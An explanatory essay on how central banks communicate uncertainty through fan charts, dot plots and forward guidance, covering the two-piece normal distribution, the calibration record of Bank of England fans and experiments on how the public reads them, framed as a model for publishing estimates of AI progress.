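# Fan charts, dot plots and forward guidance as models for publishing estimates of AI progress

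## What are fan charts, dot plots and forward guidance?

Fan charts, dot plots and forward guidance are ways in which central banks publish their views of the future. A fan chart is a graph of a forecast with shaded bands that widen over time and show the probability of different outcomes. A dot plot is a chart on which each policymaker at the US Federal Reserve marks, with an anonymous dot, the interest rate he or she considers appropriate in coming years. Forward guidance is what a central bank tells the public about the likely future path of its interest rate. Central banks have about three decades of experience with these methods. People who publish estimates of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing have a similar task, since they too must present an uncertain, changing quantity to readers who will act on it.

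### Central banks and expectations

A central bank is the public institution that manages a country's money. Its main tool is the policy rate, the short-term interest rate it sets, which other borrowing costs tend to follow. When prices rise too fast, the bank raises this rate, making loans more expensive. Households and firms then spend less, which eases the upward pressure on prices. Many central banks publish an inflation target, the rate of price increase they aim for.

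The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve (the Fed) both aim for 2% inflation, and both are missing that target. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November put UK inflation at 3.5% in September, and the Bank raised its policy rate to 4%. In *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Kevin Warsh, who chaired his first rate-setting meeting in June 2026, put US inflation at about 3.6% in August and announced a rise in the Fed's policy rate to a range of 3.75 to 4%.

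The policy rate covers very short loans, while a mortgage or a factory loan runs for years. Expectations of future short-term rates link the two. An investor with money to lend for two years can buy a two-year bond, or lend for one year and then lend again. If the one-year rate is 4% today and investors expect 2% next year, a two-year bond has to pay roughly 3%, leaving aside any extra return for risk. If the central bank then persuades investors that the rate will still be 4% next year, the two-year rate moves towards 4% at once, even though the bank has not changed its policy rate. Brookings' *What is forward guidance?* (2023) quotes a 2013 speech in which Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, gave the same explanation. He once joked that monetary policy is 98% talk and 2% action.

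Saying little also affects markets. Warsh dislikes guidance and gave little at his press conference in late October 2026, when the Fed left its rate unchanged. One fund manager complained in Mint's *Warsh is changing the Fed. Its inflation problem remains* that short-term market rates then fell, undoing some of the restraint Warsh was counting on. This is one investor's interpretation of one afternoon, but Bernanke described the same mechanism.

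### Fan charts, and the terms needed to read them

The Bank of England published its first fan chart in February 1996. *The Inflation Report projections* (Britton, Fisher and Whitley) explains how to read it. The chart shows past inflation as a line and the forecast as a red fan. The Bank judges that inflation has a 10% chance of falling inside the deepest red band, in the middle of the fan, at any given date. A pair of lighter bands, one on either side, brings the total to 20%, and further pairs bring it to 90%. The remaining 10% is the chance that inflation falls outside the fan.

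To illustrate the terms, suppose a central bank thinks these ten figures for next year's inflation are equally likely: 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6%.

- The mode is the single most likely outcome, here 2%.
- The median is the point with half the probability on each side, here 3%.
- The mean is the average, here 3.2%.
- A probability band is a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome. The range from 2 to 4% contains eight of the ten figures, so it is an 80% band.

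The mode, median and mean differ because the risks in the example are skewed upwards. The difference matters to anyone who quotes "the forecast", because the Bank of England built its fan around the mode. In the example, the mode is the most likely figure, but inflation has a 60% chance of exceeding it.

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption, called the conditioning assumption, holds. Suppose the bank drew up its ten figures on the assumption that oil stays at $100 a barrel. If oil rises to $150 and inflation reaches 7%, that does not show that the figures were badly made. The forecast also needs an assumption about interest rates, because the central bank sets them itself. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) points out that such forecasts are conditional on a path of future policy rates. In the 1990s the Bank of England assumed that its rate would not change. It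 now uses the path that financial markets have priced in.

Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets UK interest rates, uses this point to defend the Bank's record. In *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026) calls every conditional forecast a "what-if". He notes that the Bank's own evaluation attributed much of its largest recent inflation error, at the end of 2022, to energy prices and other global factors that differed from the Bank's assumptions. This seems a fair defence of the Bank's models. But most people do not read the conditioning notes, and the defence does little for a household that took the forecast as a plain statement of where inflation was going.

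The Bank also publishes scenarios, each showing a path under one set of assumptions, usually without a probability. The November 2026 report has two, one with higher energy prices and one with weaker demand, alongside a central projection with a fan chart.

### Dot plots

Four times a year, the Fed publishes its policymakers' projections for growth, unemployment, inflation and the policy rate. The dot plot shows the policy rate projections, with the rate on the vertical axis. The September 2026 edition had a column of dots for each year from 2026 to 2029 and another for the longer run. The Fed's rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), has 19 policymakers, 12 of whom vote at any one meeting. The dots are anonymous, so a reader cannot tell which belong to voters.

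Richter (2026), in *Fed Finally Hikes, Dot Plot Sees More Rate Hikes*, counted 18 dots in September for the end of 2026. Two policymakers saw no further change, 12 saw one more quarter-point rise and four saw two more. The median, which is the figure headlines report, is therefore one more rise, at 4.1%. The missing nineteenth dot is almost certainly Warsh's. Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* that he declined to submit one in June and opened a review of how the Fed communicates. That review may lead the Fed to drop the dot plot.

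According to FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026), participants submit the outcomes they think most likely. So each dot is one person's best guess with no band around it, and the spread of the dots measures disagreement among people. A column of dots looks a little like a slice through a fan chart, but it doesn't show probabilities. Four dots out of 18 at two more rises do not mean a 22% chance of two more rises. All 18 policymakers could choose the same dot while each of them felt very unsure.

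The Fed says explicitly that the dots are not commitments. *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, September 2025* (2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, warns that the projections represent "neither a committee plan nor a decision on future policy".

### Forward guidance

Central banks usually give forward guidance as a sentence in a statement or speech. Adrian (2026), in *Current Issues in Forward Guidance*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, finds that people use the term in three ways. It can mean a commitment about future rates, the publication of forecasts, or an explanation of the bank's reaction function, which is how the bank changes policy in response to the economy. Adrian prefers the narrow sense of communication about the future path of the policy rate, but acknowledges that the categories overlap in practice.

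The distinction that matters most here comes from four economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, separated guidance that forecasts from guidance that binds. Delphic guidance, which they named after the Greek oracle, only forecasts the economy and what the central bank will probably do. Odyssean guidance commits the bank to a future action that it might later prefer to avoid, much as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before his ship passed the Sirens. Two invented sentences show the difference:

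- Delphic: "On our current forecast, we expect to keep the rate at 1% through next year."
- Odyssean: "We will keep the rate at 1% through next year, even if inflation passes 2% before then."

A central bank would usually choose the second sentence in a deep slump, when the policy rate is already close to zero and the bank has no room to cut. It can still promise to keep the rate low for longer than the economy will need. If people believe the promise, long-term rates fall now and spending recovers sooner. But by the time the promise falls due, its benefits are in the past, inflation may be rising, and the bank would rather raise the rate as it normally does. People can foresee this, so they may not believe the promise. Odysseus had a rope to hold him, but Campbell and his co-authors observe that central bankers have only their reputation for accuracy and honesty. Adrian adds that when the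 economy changes, a bank that has made a promise must either break it or keep rates wrong for too long.

Guidance also differs in what it hangs on. Time-based guidance refers to a date, and state-based guidance refers to economic conditions:

- Time-based: "We expect no rise before June 2028."
- State-based: "We expect no rise before unemployment falls below 5%."

Both of these statements are Delphic, but they would be Odyssean if "we expect no rise" were changed to "we will not raise the rate". Guidance tied to a date or a condition can therefore be either a forecast or a promise. The Fed has used both dates and conditions. In August 2011 it said that economic conditions were "likely to warrant" exceptionally low rates at least through mid-2013. In December 2012 it replaced the date with conditions, saying it would hold off on raising rates while unemployment was above 6.5% and inflation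 stayed in check.

### Continuous estimates and alarms

The 6.5% figure worked a little like an alarm, since unemployment was either above it or below it. A fan chart or a median dot is a continuous estimate, which has two advantages over an alarm. First, it can show small changes. Reuters' *Fed forecasts see latest hike followed by another before end of year* (2026) reports that between June and September 2026 the Fed's median projection for 2026 inflation rose from 3.6% to 3.7%, and its estimate of the longer-run policy rate rose from 3.1% to 3.2%. An alarm set at 4% inflation would have shown neither the projected level nor the increase. Second, a continuous estimate can include a band that shows its uncertainty, whereas an alarm that has not gone off looks the same whether the danger is remote or very close.

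People can use a threshold to decide when to act, which is harder with a number that only drifts upwards. The Fed's unemployment threshold served this purpose poorly, though. The Fed dropped the 6.5% figure from its guidance in March 2014, as unemployment neared it, and did not raise rates until December 2015. However, it had never said that it would raise rates as soon as unemployment crossed the threshold.

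People also misread continuous estimates. Before 1996 the Bank of England published a single line with one shaded area around it, where the Bank expected inflation to fall just over half the time. Britton and colleagues report that small changes in the line got too much attention, and that readers often took the edges of the shading for upper and lower limits, treating a range of probability as a yes-or-no test.

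### Forecast or promise?

Even when a publisher chooses its words and shading carefully, readers may take away something it didn't intend. In 2003 the Fed wanted markets to understand that it was in no hurry to raise rates, and its chair, Alan Greenspan, proposed saying that easy policy could continue "for a considerable period". Several colleagues objected, and Greenspan assured one of them that the definition of the phrase was "very flexible". The next morning's *Wall Street Journal* headline called it a "Surprise Commitment". Two decades later, Brookings uses a pledge with the same words as its example of an explicit commitment.

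Professional forecasters, however, seem to have treated the Fed's guidance as a forecast between 1994 and 2007. Campbell and colleagues found that when the Fed unexpectedly signalled higher rates, forecasters predicted less unemployment and more inflation. Had they taken the signal simply as a decision to be tougher, they should have predicted the opposite. Their response suggests that they took it as news that the Fed thought the economy was stronger. But these were specialists in fairly calm years, so the result is weak evidence about the general public. Adrian notes that Australians understood their central bank's dated guidance during the pandemic as a promise.

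At his confirmation hearing, Warsh argued that Fed officials, once they have published their forecasts, "hold onto those forecasts longer than they should". If he is right, officials themselves can also misread a published forecast as a commitment, even when no one has promised anything.

Readers of each format may take its number as a forecast or as a promise. The same is true of figures about AI progress, where each central-bank format has a rough counterpart.

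| Format | What the reader sees | Nearest counterpart for AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fan chart | Bands of probability around a projection | A measured range |
| Dot plot | One anonymous dot for each policymaker | A spread of forecasters' dates |
| Forward guidance | A sentence about the future policy rate | A company's dated goal |

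## How is a fan chart built, and have its probabilities held up?

Sources differ on when the fan chart began. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), an article from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, dates it to 1993, when the Bank of England issued its first *Inflation Report*. Aikman, Barrett and colleagues (2010), in *Uncertainty in macroeconomic policy making*, a paper from inside the Bank of England, date it to 1996 and call the earlier graph a "trumpet".

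From the start, the Bank published a band of uncertainty known as the trumpet, but 1996 is the better date for its first fan chart. To draw the trumpet, Bank staff took the average size of their forecast errors over the previous ten years and shaded that distance above and below the central line. The band was therefore always symmetric, and its width did not depend on anyone's view of the years ahead. From February 1996 the Bank published a whole probability distribution, and its policymakers chose the width and skew. Other central banks adopted the format, and almost three quarters of the 25 that the BIS surveyed were publishing fan charts in 2025.

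### Three choices

The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which has set UK interest rates since 1997, chooses the most likely path, the width and the balance of risks for each fan. Britton and colleagues describe how this worked in early 1998. About a month before publication, the committee met Bank staff to settle the main assumptions. Staff then drafted a forecast from these assumptions, and the committee questioned and adjusted it over two more meetings.

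The most likely path is the mode. To set the width, staff start from the Bank's forecast errors over the previous ten years, and the committee decides whether the coming years look more or less uncertain than those ten years.

The balance of risks is measured by the gap between the mean forecast and the mode, which is the most likely outcome. In 1997, for example, several building societies, which are mortgage lenders owned by their customers, became banks and paid those customers windfalls. The Bank thought people would most likely spend only a little of the money in the first year, but that spending above this amount was much more likely than spending below it. In such a case, staff run the model again with the alternative assumption to see how far inflation moves, and the committee gives the alternative a probability. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a spending spree would add 1.6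 percentage points to inflation and the committee gives it a one-in-four chance. The spree then adds 0.4 points to the mean and nothing to the mode. Staff add up the contributions of all the risks to get the total gap.

If the fan does not match the committee's view, the committee asks staff to change the assumptions or their weights. The probabilities are therefore the committee's opinion, reached with the help of models.

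### The two-piece normal distribution

To turn these choices into shading, the Bank needs a curve. The ordinary bell curve, or normal distribution, has a single standard deviation (a measure of spread) and cannot lean to one side. The Bank uses a two-piece normal distribution, which joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another at the peak. Wallis (2014), in *The Two-Piece Normal, Binormal, or Double Gaussian Distribution*, traces it to a book by the German scientist Gustav Fechner that appeared in 1897, ten years after his death. Its density is:

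- f(x) = A · exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ₁²) for x at or below μ
- f(x) = A · exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ₂²) for x at or above μ
- A = 2 / (√(2π) · (σ₁ + σ₂))

Here x is the inflation rate, μ is the mode, σ₁ is the standard deviation below the mode and σ₂ the one above it. The factor A makes the two halves meet at the same height and the total probability equal one. Two formulas follow:

- Mean = μ + √(2/π) · (σ₂ − σ₁)
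- Probability of falling below the mode = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂)

The mean lies above the mode by √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the difference between the upper and lower standard deviations. The committee's choices of overall variance and the gap between mean and mode determine both deviations.

If the mode is 2.0%, the lower deviation is 1.0 and the upper deviation is 1.5, the mean exceeds the mode by 0.4 points, the same gap as in the invented spending spree example.

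| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 2.4% |
| Median | 2.3% |
| Probability below the mode of 2.0% | 40% |
| Probability above 3% | 30% |
| Probability below 1% | 13% |
| 90% band with 5% left out on each side | 0.5% to 4.6% |
| 90% band as the Bank draws it | 0.4% to 4.5% |

The first of the two bands can be calculated from tables of the normal distribution. The left half of the curve holds 40% of the probability instead of the usual 50%, so its tail probabilities shrink by a factor of 0.8. Leaving 5% below the band therefore means looking up 5% ÷ 0.8 = 6.25%, which lies 1.53 standard deviations below the mode, at 0.5%. On the right the factor is 1.2, so the value to look up is 5% ÷ 1.2 = 4.2%, which lies 1.73 standard deviations above the mode. Each standard deviation on that side is 1.5 points, which puts the upper edge at 4.6%.

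The Bank draws its bands by a different rule. It starts at the mode and moves outwards on both sides, keeping the probability density equal at the two edges, until the band contains the desired share of the probability. For this curve, both edges are the same number of standard deviations from the mode, 1.645 for a 90% band. This leaves 4% of the probability below the fan and 6% above it.

The choice matters more in the middle of the fan than at its edges. In the example the deepest red band runs from about 1.9 to 2.2%, so both the median and the mean lie outside it. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected that the Bank's preferred figure, the mode, understates average inflation over a number of years, which is how the authorities define monetary stability. He proposed bands with equal probability on each side. He also pointed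 out that choosing the mode makes sense only if a miss of a tenth of a point is as bad as a miss of three points, an "all-or-nothing" view of errors that central banks do not hold.

In the Bank of England's February 2010 fan chart, according to Aikman and colleagues, the most likely outcome at the end of the forecast was inflation below the 2% target, yet the committee thought inflation was as likely to be above the target as below it. Readers had to work this out from the widths of the red bands. The Bank did not release the mean, median and mode on the same day as the forecast because it feared that the media would reduce the forecast to one number. The fear was reasonable, but the policy made the skew very hard to see.

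The Bank also does not say how the 10% of probability outside the fan is distributed. The formula supplies figures for it, but Aikman and colleagues think publishing them would suggest a precision the committee does not have. Readers therefore cannot use the chart to judge how likely very extreme inflation is.

### Width from judgement or from past errors

The committee can adjust the width in response to news. In February 2003 it temporarily widened the fans because of the threat of war with Iraq, which past forecast errors would not have reflected.

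The Federal Reserve keeps judgement out of the number. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017), in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, set out its method:

1. Collect past forecasts from six sources: the FOMC, the Fed's staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the White House and two surveys of private forecasters.
2. For each source and each distance ahead, square the errors of the past 20 years, average them and take the square root. The result is the root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight.
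3. Average these figures across the sources.
4. Add the result to the median projection, and subtract it, to get a band. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the band holds about 70% of outcomes.

FOMC participants then say, in words, whether they think uncertainty is higher or lower than in those 20 years.

With data for 1996 to 2015, the bands extend about one percentage point either side of the forecast for inflation more than a year ahead, and two points for economic growth. For unemployment and short-term interest rates, they keep widening as the forecast looks further ahead, to 2 and 2¾ points. So if the Fed projected 5% unemployment three years ahead, a rate of 3% or 7% should not be surprising. Beyond a year or two, the typical error was larger than the ordinary variation in the figures themselves, so the forecasts explained little or nothing of what happened.

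One reason to use past errors is that people who set ranges by judgement tend to make them too narrow, even when warned. Aikman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave 90% ranges for quantities such as the diameter of the moon, and the true value fell outside the range half the time. The Fed also has a practical reason to use past errors. In 2012 the FOMC tried to produce a single agreed forecast and gave up, and agreeing on the risks around it would have been even harder.

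Using other forecasters' errors to build a fan chart seems safe, since the six sources were about equally accurate, usually to within one or two tenths of a point. Their errors were also highly correlated, typically between 0.85 and 0.98, so close agreement among forecasters is poor evidence that any of them is right.

The weakness of using past errors to set a fan chart's width is that a single shock can change it dramatically. Suppose a forecaster misses by one point every year for 20 years. The root mean squared error is 1.0. If one of those misses had been eight points, the error would be 2.0, and every band would be twice as wide. The bands would stay that wide until the bad year dropped out of the 20-year window, then halve at once, whatever was happening in the economy. With a ten-year window, the same miss would raise the error to 2.7.

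Reifschneider and Tulip find that forecast errors, especially for growth and unemployment, were substantially larger in 1996–2015, which includes the financial crisis of 2007–09, than in 1988–2007. They note that using the later figures amounts to assuming one such crisis every twenty years. BIS built fans for growth in the G7 economies with and without an adjustment for the pandemic, and the unadjusted fan was much wider. BIS warns that very wide fans dilute the message and make people doubt the forecaster. That is a poor reason to narrow a fan if the errors really were that large. But forecasters cannot work out from one pandemic how often to expect another, so they have to make a judgement even when the method is meant to avoid it.

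### How to test a probability

Outcomes should fall outside a 90% band one time in ten, so one outcome is little evidence of whether the band is accurate. Evaluators need many forecasts to test calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. They test it in two main ways.

The simpler way to check a fan chart's calibration is to count how often outcomes fall inside each band. The 50% band, for example, should contain half of them. The other way, the probability integral transform, uses the whole distribution. For each forecast, the evaluator finds the percentile at which the actual outcome fell. In the worked example, inflation of 3% would fall at the 70th percentile. If the fans are well calibrated, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they bunch around 50, the fans are too wide, and if they pile up at both ends, the fans are too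 narrow. A pile at the top alone means that the forecasts were too low.

Forecasts overlap, which weakens both tests. Two-year forecasts made one quarter apart cover mostly the same period, so one surprise causes errors in several fans in a row. The 22 two-year inflation forecasts that the Bank could check in 2005 together covered a little over seven years, which is only long enough for three two-year periods that do not overlap.

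The Bank's fan charts assume a path for interest rates, which makes the results harder to interpret. *Forecasting for monetary policy* shows how far the path markets expect can be from actual rates. In 2010–11 markets expected rises that did not happen, and in the early 2020s they kept expecting lower rates than the Bank went on to set. Evaluators still count outcomes when the assumptions were wrong, and add a caveat, because excluding those forecasts would leave almost nothing to test.

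### The record

The early inflation fans were too wide. The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005) counted how many outcomes fell in the central bands. Inflation here means RPIX, which measures retail prices without mortgage interest.

| Forecast | Outcomes checked | In the 30% band | In the 50% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year ahead | 24 | 46% | 63% |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 22 | 36% | 82% |
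| Growth, one year ahead | 25 | 32% | 52% |
| Growth, two years ahead | 21 | 24% | 71% |

A formal test that allows for overlap rejected the inflation fans at every horizon beyond a year. It also rejected the growth fans for the first few quarters ahead, because statisticians kept revising the growth figures, often upwards, after the Bank had made its forecasts. The Bank responded by widening the growth fans at those short horizons. Outside researchers, including Clements, Wallis, and Mitchell and Hall, had already noticed that inflation stayed closer to the Bank's two-year projections than the bands implied. Another group used other methods to build a fan for late 2002, which was about half as wide as the Bank's.

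In the 2005 article, Bank of England staff doubted that the fans should have been narrower. They could not explain why the economy had become so stable, so they could not promise that the stability would last. They also argued, correctly, that a risk may have been real even if it never materialised. Meanwhile, the width of the inflation fan followed a rolling ten-year window and had almost halved since 1998, so the Bank's bands were narrowing in the years before the worst financial crisis in decades.

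After the financial crisis, critics complained that the bands were too narrow, and the Bank's governing body commissioned an outside review. Stockton's *Review of the Monetary Policy Committee's Forecasting Capability* (2012) sorted outcomes into fifths of the forecast distribution. If the forecast probabilities were accurate, each fifth would hold about 20% of outcomes. From August 2007, inflation outcomes fell overwhelmingly in the top fifth and growth outcomes mostly in the bottom fifth. Even over the whole period from 1999, including the calm years, about 40% of inflation outcomes fell in the top fifth and more than 30% of one-year growth outcomes in the bottom fifth.

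The Bank's fans after 2007 were centred in the wrong place as well as too narrow, because they missed on the same side quarter after quarter, whereas a fan that is only too narrow misses on both sides. The typical error in the one-year inflation forecast rose from 0.46 points before the crisis to 1.80 after it began. Private forecasters did nearly as badly, with their error rising from 0.40 to 1.60. Stockton accepted most of the Bank's explanations, such as oil prices and a weaker pound, but thought the Bank's run of errors might also reflect inertia, since each forecast started from the last one.

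Inflation then surged in 2021–22. *Forecasting for monetary policy* evaluated the Bank's forecasts for 2014 to 2023. The average absolute error a year ahead was 0.9 percentage points in the first five years and 2.4 in the last five, when the largest error was 7.4. Two years ahead, the largest was 8.8. A 90% band based only on the errors of the first five years would have extended less than two points either side of the forecast. The Bank also overestimated inflation for the last quarter of 2022, forecasting 13.1% one quarter ahead when the actual figure was about 10.8%.

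The evaluation still found that the Bank generally beat two mechanical benchmarks, one that repeats the latest inflation figure and one that extrapolates from past inflation. The Bank was also about as accurate as a panel of about 30 professional forecasters. But these tests compare only the most likely figures, so they don't show whether the intended share of outcomes fell within the Bank's bands.

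The Fed's ranges seem to have done better. Reifschneider and Tulip report that 72% of the FOMC's growth projections from late 2007 to 2015 fell within the band that should hold about 70%, with 78% for unemployment and 75% for inflation. But this is an easy test, because the bands are based on errors from 1996 to 2015, including the financial crisis, and that full record didn't exist in 2007. The growth and unemployment projections would have looked worse against the narrower bands available at the time. The forecasters in the study also overestimated short-term interest rates, by an average of 1.8 percentage points just over three years ahead.

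To be useful, a fan chart needs resolution as well as good calibration. Resolution is the ability to give high probabilities when an event is coming and low ones when it is not. A forecaster who says every quarter that inflation has a 50% chance of exceeding its target may be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show when that is more or less likely. *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts* tests the Bank's fan charts for both and adds to the earlier evidence of their limitations.

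### One peak, two futures

Widening a fan does not help when the future splits into distinct paths. Suppose inflation in two years will settle near either 2% or 6%, with equal chances and a standard deviation of half a point around each. A single bell curve with the right mean and variance would peak at 4%, and its darkest band, meant to hold 10% of the probability, would run from about 3.7 to 4.3%. The true chance of inflation in that range is about 1 in 4,000, so the chart would be darkest over one of the least likely outcomes between the two paths.

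BIS notes that forecasts in 2020 depended on whether a Covid-19 vaccine would arrive in time, and in 2021–22 on whether high inflation would fade by itself, persist or set off a wage-price spiral. Aikman and colleagues explain why economies are prone to such different outcomes. A bank's depositors may all stay or all run, depending on what each expects the others to do, so the same bank can end up in either state.

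With a two-piece normal distribution, the committee can show a second possible path for inflation only through the skew. Money: Inside Out's *Who knew about the skew?* quotes Dave Ramsden, a deputy governor, who in November 2022 described a "historically large skew" in the inflation fan as the Bank's way of quantifying the risk that inflation would persist. A large skew raises the mean and the chance of high inflation, but it spreads the extra probability smoothly along one side of the fan. The committee may instead have been worried about a separate path with its own most likely rate.

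In 1998 Britton and colleagues wrote that the Bank's committee could choose a distribution with two peaks if two quite distinct scenarios were nearly equally likely, although the rule for drawing the bands might need to change. The committee would then have to agree on both paths and on the odds of each. Ben Bernanke's 2024 review urged the Bank to replace the fan chart with scenarios. Central banks that publish scenarios usually avoid having to agree on the odds by attaching no probabilities.

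## Do ordinary readers see a fan chart as uncertainty?

A fan chart with well-judged bands can still fail if readers don't take the shading to mean uncertainty. In *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper from July 2026, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues tested how people interpret fan charts. They first asked people to read several kinds of forecast chart, then ran a longer experiment in which the forecast turned out wrong and measured how far people still followed it. The four economists, one of whom works at the Bank, argue for keeping the fan chart, which Ben Bernanke's review had urged the Bank to drop.

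### Reading the chart

For the first part, the researchers recruited 300 people, representative of the UK public, through the online survey platform Prolific. They also recruited 75 experts, including economics PhD students, financial journalists and central bank staff, through personal contacts. Each person saw five charts of inflation in an invented economy and answered questions about them. Participants earned £3, plus up to £2.10 for correct answers.

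The formats included a single line (a point forecast), a fan with 70% and 90% bands, and two dotted lines marking a range that should contain 99% of outcomes. A box-and-whisker plot had a box covering the middle half of outcomes and thin lines extending to 99%. A dot plot showed the best guesses of nine forecasters, and a "speedometer" dial had probabilities printed beside coloured zones. A short text explained each chart.

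About 80% of the public and over 95% of the experts identified the central forecast correctly in every format, so the shading did not hide it. Results differed more between formats on questions about uncertainty. The table gives the estimated share of the public who answered each of three such questions correctly.

| Format | Said inflation was "most likely" to move a certain way, not that it "definitely" would | Saw that outcomes near the forecast are more likely | Read off the right probability |
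|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 70% | 54% | 0% |
| Fan chart | 68% | 68% | 50% |
| 99% range | 68% | 60% | 17% |
| Dot plot | 61% | 60% | under 1% |
| Box and whisker | 74% | 59% | 42% |
| Speedometer | 75% | 65% | 42% |

The last column covers a question about how likely inflation was to be between two given figures. Nobody could answer it from the line or the dots, because neither shows probabilities. The fan did best among the formats that do. Half of the public and 80% of the experts chose the right answer with it. That is a respectable result for a chart, but it is rather worrying for a publisher, because the public had just read what the bands meant and could earn money by using them.

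The first column comes closest to testing whether readers can tell a forecast from a promise, and the fan made no difference there. About three people in ten chose "definitely", got the direction wrong or didn't know, whether they saw a fan or a bare line. So the fan helped some readers work out the odds, but it doesn't seem to have stopped others from treating the central path as settled.

The line misled people in a different way. When McMahon and colleagues asked how much uncertainty it showed, half of the public correctly answered that they couldn't tell, while the other half thought there was little. On a scale from 1 (not at all uncertain) through 3 (moderately uncertain) to 5 (extremely uncertain), the line scored about 2.2 and the fan 2.7.

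The dot plot scored the same as the line. Many readers took a tight cluster of dots as a sign that the outcome was fairly certain, when it shows only that the forecasters agreed. More than three quarters of the public also made up a specific probability for an inflation range when looking at a line or dots.

On a scale of 1 to 7 for ease, where 4 means neither easy nor difficult, the public gave the line chart 4.9 and the fan chart 4.1. The researchers' description of fan charts as "well understood" therefore overstates the result. The speedometer was slightly more accurate than the fan on the researchers' combined scores, but people disliked it, especially the experts. The fan looks like the best compromise among the six formats.

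### When the forecast misses

A central bank wants people to expect roughly the inflation it forecasts, because those expectations affect wages, prices and borrowing. Economists call this anchoring. A single confident number might anchor expectations well until it proves wrong, and then people might stop relying on the bank's forecasts. In a talk, McMahon (2025) described this trade-off as "Influence today vs influence tomorrow".

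To measure both, the researchers ran an experiment in four stages:

1. Participants saw 12 years of inflation in an invented economy, with the central bank's forecast for each year. They forecast inflation for the current year and the next two, and gave a range around each forecast.
2. They saw the central bank's new forecast, as a line, a narrow fan (70%) or a wide fan (90%), and could revise their answers.
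3. They learned the actual inflation rate for the first year, which missed the forecast by a random amount in a random direction. They could revise again.
4. They saw the bank's updated forecast in the same format and revised a last time.

About 800 people, representative of the UK public, each went through the experiment twice, once with a line and once with a fan. The abstract's figure of 1,600 participants is the number of runs. The researchers paid them for accurate forecasts and for ranges that contained the outcome, with narrower ranges earning more.

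A miss counted as "unlucky" if it moved inflation away from the bank's forecast for two years later, and "lucky" if it moved inflation towards it. The researchers measured anchoring as the distance between a participant's forecast and the bank's. The bank's forecast was the best possible one because the researchers had generated the economy from a known model.

The share of participants within half a percentage point of the best forecast for the final year rose from 65% before the bank published anything to 90% after they saw its forecast. A single miss brought the share back down to 65%, and the bank's next forecast raised it to 84%.

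The table shows how much further fan readers were from the best forecast than line readers were, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A minus sign means fan readers were closer. The last column uses only each person's first run, before anyone had seen both formats. Figures in brackets could be due to chance at the usual 5% level.

| Point in the experiment | Both runs | First run only |
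|---|---|---|
| After the bank's first forecast | +3 | +5 |
| After a miss of any kind | (−1) | (+2) |
| After an unlucky miss | −5 | (0) |
| After a large unlucky miss | −12 | (−6) |
| After a large unlucky miss upwards | −25 | −15 |
| After the updated forecast, all misses | (+1) | (+4) |

The fan has a small drawback at the start and can bring a much larger benefit later. After a large upward miss that took inflation away from its expected path, readers shown a line moved about 29 basis points further from the best forecast than they did after other misses. Readers shown a fan had almost none of that extra movement. McMahon and colleagues call the fan an "insurance policy" and estimate that the benefit is about five times as large as the drawback.

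That ratio uses their largest estimate of the saving. The first run alone gives 15 basis points, and so does an analysis of both runs that doesn't adjust for each person's general habits. By a rough calculation, with a cost of 3 and a saving of 25, the fan's saving offsets its cost if about one forecast in eight ends in a large upward miss of the unlucky kind. With a cost of 5 and a saving of 15, one in three must. The line and the fan did about equally well on average across all the misses in the experiment.

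So the case for the fan chart depends on its value when forecasts miss badly. Central banks do have such misses, and the inflation surge of 2021–22 was the kind for which the fan helped most in the experiment. However, each run contained only one miss, so nobody knows whether the fan would still help through a string of misses like the Bank's after 2007.

The protection also faded quickly. Once participants saw the updated forecast, the difference between fan and line readers was too small to distinguish from chance, even after the worst misses. The researchers conclude that the effect persists into this stage, but their estimates don't establish that. Their better argument is that people outside an experiment may stop listening to a central bank after a bad miss, and so never see the updated forecast that brought the participants back.

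The experiment also assumes that readers do well to stay close to the bank's forecasts. That is right when the forecasts are the best possible and misses are pure bad luck, but real forecasters also miss because their view of the economy is wrong. If a fan chart makes readers more forgiving of bad luck, it probably also makes them more forgiving of bad forecasting and slower to notice the difference. The experiment cannot measure the size of this effect because its central bank never had the wrong model.

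### How wide people think the future is

Participants were far too sure of their own forecasts. McMahon and colleagues asked them for bounds that would "almost certainly include the true value". Between 65% and 75% of the answers were narrower than the interquartile range of past inflation, which was 1.25 percentage points wide and held the middle half of the figures participants had seen. A range of that width would contain the outcome only about half the time.

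The payment rule may explain some of this, because it rewarded narrow ranges as long as they contained the outcome. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since people tend to set ranges too narrow in other experiments as well. After watching the bank miss, participants changed where they thought inflation was going but did not clearly widen their ranges.

Fans helped readers see uncertainty here, and the wider fan helped more. After the bank's first forecast, readers shown the 90% fan gave wider ranges than readers shown a line, by about 10% of the benchmark. For the 70% fan the difference was about 1%, which could be chance. The wide fan's advantage was largest, at 14%, after a large upward miss caused by bad luck. The researchers say that fans, and wide ones in particular, help the public to "learn" how uncertain forecasts are.

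But the effect was small. Participants shown a line gave ranges roughly one percentage point wide, and those shown the wide fan gave ranges about an eighth of a point wider. If inflation follows a bell curve with the spread that participants saw, a 90% range would be about three points wide, so the wide-fan group gave ranges about a third as wide as they should have been, minutes after seeing a chart with the 90% band drawn on it.

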